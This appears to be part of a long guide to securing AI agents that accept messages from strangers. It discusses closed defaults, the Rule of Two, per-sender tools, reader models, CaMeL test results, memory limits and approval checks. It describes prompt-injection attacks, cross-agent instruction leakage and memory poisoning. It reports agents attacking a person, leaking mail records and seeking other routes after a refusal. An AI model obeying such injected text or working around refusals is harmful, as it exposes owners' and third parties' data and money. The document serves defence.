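Some developers think agents should be closed to strangers unless the owner decides otherwise. OpenClaw's pairing default follows this approach, and Vida calls an allowlist the safest default. Vida recommends its open setting only for agents that need mail from unknown senders, and that setting still admits only messages that pass authentication.

The main argument for a closed default is that many people never change their settings. Someone who sets up an agent to organise their calendar probably hasn't thought about what a stranger could ask it. Wrongly blocking a message is also usually easier to correct than wrongly letting one through. A genuine sender who is blocked can often telephone or try again, but nobody can recall bank details once an agent has sent them. Some of those details may belong to the owner's friends and customers, who had no say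 in the settings.

But every customer starts as a stranger, and so does a journalist who wants to check a story. A new haulier might offer to carry load 4471 for 10% less. If the freight company's agent accepts messages only from its current hauliers, the company will never learn about the offer and will keep paying the old price. Closed addresses can protect established businesses from newcomers, even when nobody intends that. The owners of these addresses may also underestimate the loss, because they don't see the messages they miss.

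People an agent has wronged have an especially good claim to be heard. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had never dealt with him before he closed its proposal, so he is unlikely to have been on a list of approved contacts. The formula above leaves out people like him, because *V* includes only a message's value to the owner. Some products also let an agent write to people who can't reply to it. Vida's settings restrict incoming mail but not outgoing mail, so an agent with an allowlist could email a stranger and never receive the stranger's request to stop.

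Supporters of closed defaults can reply that these people need to reach the owner, which doesn't require access to the agent. A company can publish a separate address that a person reads. This works well for complaints, which are usually few and often need human judgement. It works less well for ordinary enquiries, since many owners set up an agent because nobody had time to read them. A customer may well prefer an agent's reply within a minute to an employee's three weeks later.

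A business can also use two agents. One answers strangers and has no access to private files or payments, while the other has that access and accepts messages only from approved senders. This answers much of the objection to closed defaults, as long as the first agent can't simply forward strangers' messages to the second. Two agents take more work to set up, and a newcomer with an unusual request may still have to wait for a person.

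A closed default seems right for a personal agent that can use its owner's accounts. An owner who needs to hear from strangers usually knows it and can change the setting, but one who left an agent open without thinking may not realize it until after an attack. A business's public-facing agent has to be open, so its powers should be limited from the start. Any agent that writes to strangers should accept their replies, including requests to stop. Owners can have software send blocked senders one short message with a link to a form or a person's address. This message should go only to senders who pass DMARC, so that it doesn't reach people whose addresses someone forged.

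## Limiting what a stranger's message can cause

An attacker will sometimes get through an admission policy that accepts new senders, and can get through even a closed one by taking over an approved sender's account. The owner should therefore plan for the model to receive a hostile message and act on it. The harm then depends on what the agent can read, whom it can write to, what it can change and what it keeps in memory.

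### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that the attacker controls, and can send information out. If an agent meets all three conditions, the attacker can email it and ask it to forward its owner's password resets.

Owners can easily overlook that an agent without email can still leak a password by opening a web page whose address contains the password, because whoever runs the site sees the address. Restricting the agent to well-known sites helps, but OpenAI points out that many of these redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can sometimes use a trusted site to send the request on to his own site.

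Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds a design rule on Willison's idea. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

A new session starts with an empty context. If an agent needs all three properties in the same session, a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions.

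Property C of the Rule of Two is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers changes an agent makes. When Natalie persuaded Ash to reset its own mail account, she stole nothing, so the trifecta doesn't cover the damage. Under the Rule of Two, Ash would have needed its owner's approval for the reset.

An agent can follow the rule and still cause harm. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, so it probably had little private data to leak. It read strangers' comments and published blog posts, which requires only A and C. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address spam or an agent's own mistakes.

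### Which property a public agent can give up

An agent that answers strangers has A and C by design. Meta's hypothetical mailbox assistant, Email-Bot, can give up A by reading mail only from trusted senders. It can also restrict C by writing only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. *Agentic Email* (2026) describes a strict version of this, in which the agent can read mail but has no internet connection. It saves draft replies in a plain text file so that formatting can't hide anything from the reviewer.

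Both approaches suit a personal mailbox. At the freight company, the first would block new hauliers, and the second would require an employee to check every reply, which is the work the company wanted to avoid.

The agent needs some private data, since it has to know when load 4471 is due, but it needs only what the current sender is already entitled to see. If the agent could read only Northroad's loads while dealing with Northroad, and could reply only to Northroad, a haulier from Northroad who gained complete control of it would learn only Northroad's delivery dates.

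Most agents don't work this way by default. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls OpenClaw and similar agents insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action and privileged access in a single loop. An owner can separate these three elements in stages.

### A separate session for each sender

If each sender has a separate session, the model receives only that person's messages, so a stranger can't get it to reveal what another sender wrote. One hostile email also can't make the agent suspicious of everyone else, as happened when the email agent Fiu read its mail in batches. Software should choose the session by the sender's verified address or account ID, not the display name.

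Separate sessions still share the agent's abilities. By default, an OpenClaw agent with the message tool can send messages to other conversations and other chat services. A stranger who can't see the depot manager's conversation could still ask the agent to post in it, unless the owner restricts the tool. Sessions may also share a disk. OpenClaw can run each session's tools in a separate container, a walled-off environment with its own files, but Sophos notes that the owner has to turn this on. OpenClaw's documentation calls these containers an imperfect boundary.

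Isolating sessions can also remove useful information, as happened when Ash obeyed someone impersonating Chris in a private channel. Every session should therefore use the same list of verified identities and blocked senders.

### Tools and data that depend on the sender

Before the model starts, ordinary software can look up the sender's status and give the model only the tools that status allows. An unknown sender's session might have a single tool, for leaving a message for staff. A verified haulier's session might also have tools for looking up a load and changing its date. The software won't run a tool that the session doesn't have, however persuasive the email is.

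The tools should also limit what data the model can reach. A carelessly designed tool returns the record for any load number the model gives it, so a haulier could talk the model into looking up a competitor's load. A safer tool gets the haulier's ID from the program and searches only that haulier's loads. A reply tool with no recipient field can answer only the person who wrote. Aditya could not have obtained 124 email records from Ash if Ash had been unable to read the mailbox in sessions with non-owners.

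These limits don't help when the sender's status allows the harmful action. A thief who controls Northroad's mailbox can postpone every load Northroad is carrying. The company could let each haulier change three dates a day and have a person review any further changes. This would occasionally inconvenience an honest haulier who has to postpone more than three loads because of a snowstorm.

### A reader model without tools

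The owner can go further and keep strangers' text away from any model that has tools. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern, in which a model without tools reads the stranger's message and a separate model uses the tools.

The reader passes on only fixed fields. For a haulier, these could be one of six types of request, one of his five current loads and a date in the next 30 days. Even if an email completely manipulates the reader, the result is still one of 900 combinations (6 × 5 × 30), all of which the haulier could have requested honestly. Ordinary software should check that each field contains an allowed value. Adding a free-text field, such as "reason for delay", would let instructions through again if the second model could read it.

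The reader can't tell whether the message is true. If the haulier falsely says he will arrive on Friday, the field will still contain Friday. Some messages won't fit any of the six types, such as a haulier's question about whether the depot can unload a boat. The agent can send these to a person, or to a model that has only public information and can only reply to the sender.

### Tracking which data came from strangers

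CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds labels to this arrangement. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension, explains how CaMeL works. Suppose the owner tells the agent to find the new delivery date in Northroad's latest email and send it to the warehouse.

1. A planner model reads the owner's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't see the email.
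2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A reader model without tools extracts the date.
4. The interpreter stores the date with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the owner's rules.

If the email also asks for the company's price list, the program won't send it because it has no step for doing so. The labels guard against a different attack, in which the email changes the data used in a legitimate step. If the program had taken the warehouse's address from the email, an attacker could have substituted his own. A rule that delivery data may go only to recipients in the company's records would block that message.

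A sandbox restricts what a program can reach on a computer or network, but it can't make this distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email at all, an injected instruction can make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

CaMeL needs some adaptation for an agent with a public address, because it starts from a trusted user's request. When a stranger's email activates the agent, there is no such request, and if the program passes the email to the planner as one, the protection disappears. The owner has to supply the request in advance as a standing instruction, such as "when a haulier reports a new date for a load he is carrying, change it and confirm". The email can then affect which of the prepared steps run, but it can't add new ones.

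### Instructions that pass between agents

Protecting each agent separately may not protect a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that all ran CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. The researchers had hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

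The database agent and the coordinator handled the hidden text as data, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions. The notification agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the outside address. The freight company could have the same problem if one agent answered strangers and passed their requests to another with more access.

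Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which divides each message between agents into an instruction that can't contain anything from a tool and a set of sealed values that the receiving agent's planner can't see. They tested 949 attacks on each of five models and measured the loss of usefulness on a separate set of 112 professional tasks.

| System | Attacks that succeeded, average | Fall in tasks completed, all five models | Fall in tasks completed, two strongest models |
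|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | | |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points | 13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 points | about 14.3 points |

The weaker models account for most of the improvement in security. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, compared with 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. For the two strongest models, multi-CaMeL reduced usefulness by about 14 points and prevented very few attacks.

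This probably understates CaMeL's value, because attackers who adapt to an agent do much better than a fixed set of attacks. CaMeL's protection also doesn't depend on the planner detecting an attack, since the planner never receives the attacker's text. But the tested systems had no rules about where data could go, so the results measure how well CaMeL blocks injected actions, not how well it handles false data or data sent to the wrong place.

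Part of the lost usefulness comes from planning without seeing the data. The planner has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added these formats to the tools' descriptions. The freight company would have less trouble with this than a general assistant, because its agent handles the same few requests every day. A programmer could write and test plans for those requests once, so the agent wouldn't need a planner model for them.

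### What a stranger's message may leave in memory

Memory makes the Rule of Two harder to apply, because a session in which no stranger writes still has property A if the model reads a note that a stranger's earlier message produced.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) argues that memory makes the trifecta more dangerous because an attacker can spread an attack over several messages. In January, the company criticised OpenClaw for storing web pages, owners' commands and other text in the same way, without assigning a trust level or expiry date. The company sells security software and presents no measurements of such attacks, but Ash had a similar weakness when its memory held a link to a "constitution" that a researcher could still edit.

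For example, a fraudster who controls Northroad's mailbox could send a new phone number for its finance office on Monday and ask to change its bank details on Thursday. If the agent had saved the number in its notes, its confirmation call would go to the fraudster. Neither message contains an instruction that a filter would likely catch.

The owner can prevent this by deciding where a stranger's message may write:

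| Kind of memory | May a stranger's message change it? | How long the entry lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's own record, in fixed fields such as delivery dates | Yes, within the sender's permissions | Until 30 days after delivery |
| A short summary of the conversation, used only in that sender's sessions | Yes, up to a fixed length | 90 days |
| Contact details and bank accounts | No, only a request for a person to review | Until the person decides |
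| General notes, the agent's instructions and its list of permissions | No | Not applicable |

The program should add the sender's ID and the date to every entry in a way the model can't alter. The phone number in Monday's email would then remain recorded as a claim sent from Northroad's mailbox, and the agent couldn't use it to verify anything. If the company later discovers the theft, it can delete every entry from that mailbox without wiping the agent's whole memory.

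The 30- and 90-day expiry periods are judgements that suit freight, where most disputes come up soon after delivery. Expiry makes the agent a little less useful, because a haulier who can never deliver before nine will have to say so again every few months unless an employee reads the note and makes it permanent.

### Checks before an agent acts

Companies that sell agents often require approval for important actions. By default, a person must approve anything that OpenAI's workspace agents write or change, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. Mistral's agent, Work, asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*.

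OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules that owners can set and "a separate check before dots act". A separate check helps against strangers because the model that has just read a persuasive email doesn't decide alone. It works best if the checker sees the proposed action and the owner's rules but not the email, which might persuade the checker too. For the persistent agents it runs itself, OpenAI combines automatic review with a sandbox, identities for the agents and monitoring, according to its developer blog.

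Asking the owner to approve actions is less reliable than it sounds. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. In a third group, a model reviewed the actions.

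About 40% of the unwanted actions went ahead when people judged each one, 46% when the model did, and 60% under the standing rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when asked, approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules.

Yan's study involved no attacker, so owners could approve hostile requests at a higher or lower rate. If an owner approved 40% of hostile actions, asking for approval would stop 60% of the attacks that reached that step. That would be useful, but not enough by itself to protect a bank account.

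Professionals also get careless. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of those 105, often because users had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

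*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that commercial agents often give owners a choice between constant prompts and a reviewing model that owners can barely control. A better solution is to need fewer approvals. Letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut its prompts by 84%, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The freight company can similarly let its agent act freely within each sender's permissions and ask a person only about the few requests outside them.

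The program, not the model, should write the approval prompt, because a manipulated model could describe a theft as routine. A refusal should also apply to the goal, not just the method. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for alternative paths after a refusal, so an agent that can't email a file may try to upload it instead.

### A request to change bank details

Suppose a thief takes over Northroad's mailbox and emails the freight company from accounts@northroad.example. He says that Northroad has changed banks and asks the company to pay Northroad's $8,400 invoice into a new account by five o'clock. He adds that the depot manager has already agreed and gives a number to call with any questions. The email passes DMARC because the mailbox is real, and the address is on the allowlist.

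The software opens a session for Northroad that can look up the company's loads and invoices but has no tool for making payments or editing bank details. A reader model without tools then sorts the email and returns the request type "change of bank details", the invoice number and the new account number. Its output has no field for the deadline or the manager's supposed agreement, so neither is passed on.

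Ordinary software checks that the invoice exists and that the account number has a valid format. The new number is labeled as coming from an email, and the company's rules forbid copying such numbers into the payment system. The software can only create a pending request and put the invoice on hold. It sends the writer a fixed reply saying that the company will confirm the change by phone using the contact details on file. The reply doesn't reveal the phone number or the old account.

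An employee sees a prompt with the old account, the last two digits of the new account, the amount and a phone number that Northroad gave when it signed its contract. To approve the request, the employee has to call that number, ask Northroad to read out the new account number and type it in. She can't get the full number from the prompt, so she can't skip the call or rely on a guess.

Northroad's bookkeeper says that nobody has changed banks. The employee rejects the request, and the software suspends Northroad's mailbox and moves its waiting messages to a folder for a person to review. It also lists every change made through the mailbox in the past month, since one of them might be an earlier part of the same fraud. Northroad arranges its deliveries by phone until it recovers its account.

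If the reader had mistaken the email for a question about delivery, the agent might have sent a useless answer, but the delivery plan contains no step that changes a bank account. For large sums, the company could also require a second employee's approval and wait three days before paying a new account, in case the thief controls Northroad's phone line too. An honest supplier would get its money a few days late, which is a burden for a small haulier.

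### Contact policies for four agents

OpenAI recommends giving an agent the same controls that a human worker would have in a similar job. A personal secretary, a shop assistant and a private seller would need different rules, and a program that answers other programs has no close human equivalent. The policies below assume that reading and answering a message costs about ten cents, and their amounts are starting points that an owner should adjust.

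| | Personal assistant | Customer-service desk | Marketplace seller | Endpoint for other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | The owner, approved contacts and people answering the agent's own emails | Anyone | Anyone with a marketplace account who asks about a current listing | Agents that sign requests with a registered key |
| What activates the model | The owner's messages at once, other mail every 30 minutes | Each message, after software removes junk and automatic mail | Each message between 8 am and 9 pm | A valid request that ordinary software can't answer |
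| What it may disclose | Free times for a meeting | Public information, plus a verified customer's own orders | The listing and the neighbourhood, then the address once the owner confirms a pickup | Fixed fields that the caller's registration allows |
| What needs approval | Payments, deletions, sharing files and writing to anyone the owner hasn't named | Refunds above $50 each or $500 a day in total, account resets and new bank details | Any pickup, and any price below the owner's minimum | New registrations and wider permissions |
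| Spending cap on model fees | $2 a day | $100 a day for verified customers and $100 for everyone else | 5% of the asking price per listing | $1 a day per caller and $50 in total |
| When it stops replying | After four replies without the owner taking part | After eight replies, when a person takes over | When the item sells, or after six replies to a buyer without a deal | When the task ends, or after ten messages |
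| When it tells the owner | At once about requests for money, passwords or files, and daily about new contacts | At once about threats, danger or suspected fraud, with daily totals | At once about a proposed pickup or a low offer | When spending reaches a cap, a key changes or refusals rise sharply |

Software should enforce all of these limits. Every agent should also stop writing to anyone who asks it to stop, even if it has replies left.

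The personal assistant has the strictest admission rule because it can reach the most private data and has the least need to hear from strangers. A customer-service desk has to admit strangers, since new customers have no history with the company. The marketplace seller can require an account and a current listing because the marketplace already provides both, and buyers can no longer contact the agent once the item is gone. The endpoint for other agents can require a registered key because agents can sign their requests automatically, though this would be too burdensome for a person asking about a lost parcel.

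The personal assistant runs on a timer because a friend can usually wait half an hour for a reply, and so that other people can't decide how often it runs. The agents for customers and buyers start when a message arrives, because those people may go elsewhere if nobody answers. The seller's agent stops at nine in the evening because its owner has to confirm pickups and may be asleep later. The endpoint seldom needs a model because programs can send requests in a fixed format, and ordinary software can return a delivery date almost for free.

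Each agent's disclosure rule depends on what its correspondents need. Someone arranging lunch needs to know when the owner is free, but not that she is at a hospital for the rest of the day. A customer needs the details of his order, and a buyer eventually needs an address. The endpoint has the narrowest rule because a program can ask thousands of small questions and combine the answers. A program that asked for the status of every load number could work out who the freight company's customers are. The owner should therefore also limit the number of questions.

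The personal assistant can ask for approval fairly often, because few people write to it and its owner knows most of them. Customer-service staff would get too many prompts if they had to approve every refund. The $50 limit lets small refunds through without approval, and the cap on the daily total prevents 1,000 people with convincing stories from collecting $50,000. The seller has to approve each pickup because a stranger will come to his home, but an offer at or above his minimum price needs no further approval. At the endpoint, software could make requests faster than anyone could read them, so a request outside the caller's permissions fails immediately, and a person decides only whether to change the permissions.

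The spending caps depend on what the messages are worth. Two dollars pays for 20 messages a day, which is plenty for most people's approved contacts. The customer-service desk can handle 1,000 messages from verified customers and 1,000 from others, with separate budgets so that a flood of strangers can't shut out customers. For the selling agent, a percentage of the item's price makes more sense than a daily sum, since an owner wouldn't want to spend $20 selling a $15 lamp. At 5%, a $100 keyboard would get $5, or 50 messages. A caller at the endpoint can start the model only about ten times a day, because a faulty program can repeat a request all night.

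Four replies should be enough for the personal assistant to arrange a meeting, and if the exchange runs longer, the owner probably needs to step in. Customers' problems take more explaining, but a customer who has already written eight times deserves to talk to a person. Six replies give a buyer enough chance to negotiate, and one who still hasn't agreed on a price may be testing how low the agent will go. The endpoint should stop replying as soon as the task is done, and should not send a thank-you or respond to one.

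The personal assistant should report any request for money, passwords or files at once because even an approved contact's account may have been stolen. A customer-service manager would soon ignore alerts for every odd message, so most should go in the daily totals. The seller needs to hear about pickups and low offers immediately because a buyer is waiting for an answer. The endpoint's owner can learn little from individual messages, but a sudden rise in refused requests may mean that somebody is searching for a weakness.

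Some agents do more than one of these jobs. Meta's Muse can act as a personal assistant and answer buyers on Marketplace. The owner should run each job in a separate session with its own tools and memory, so that a buyer asking about a keyboard can't reach the owner's mailbox.
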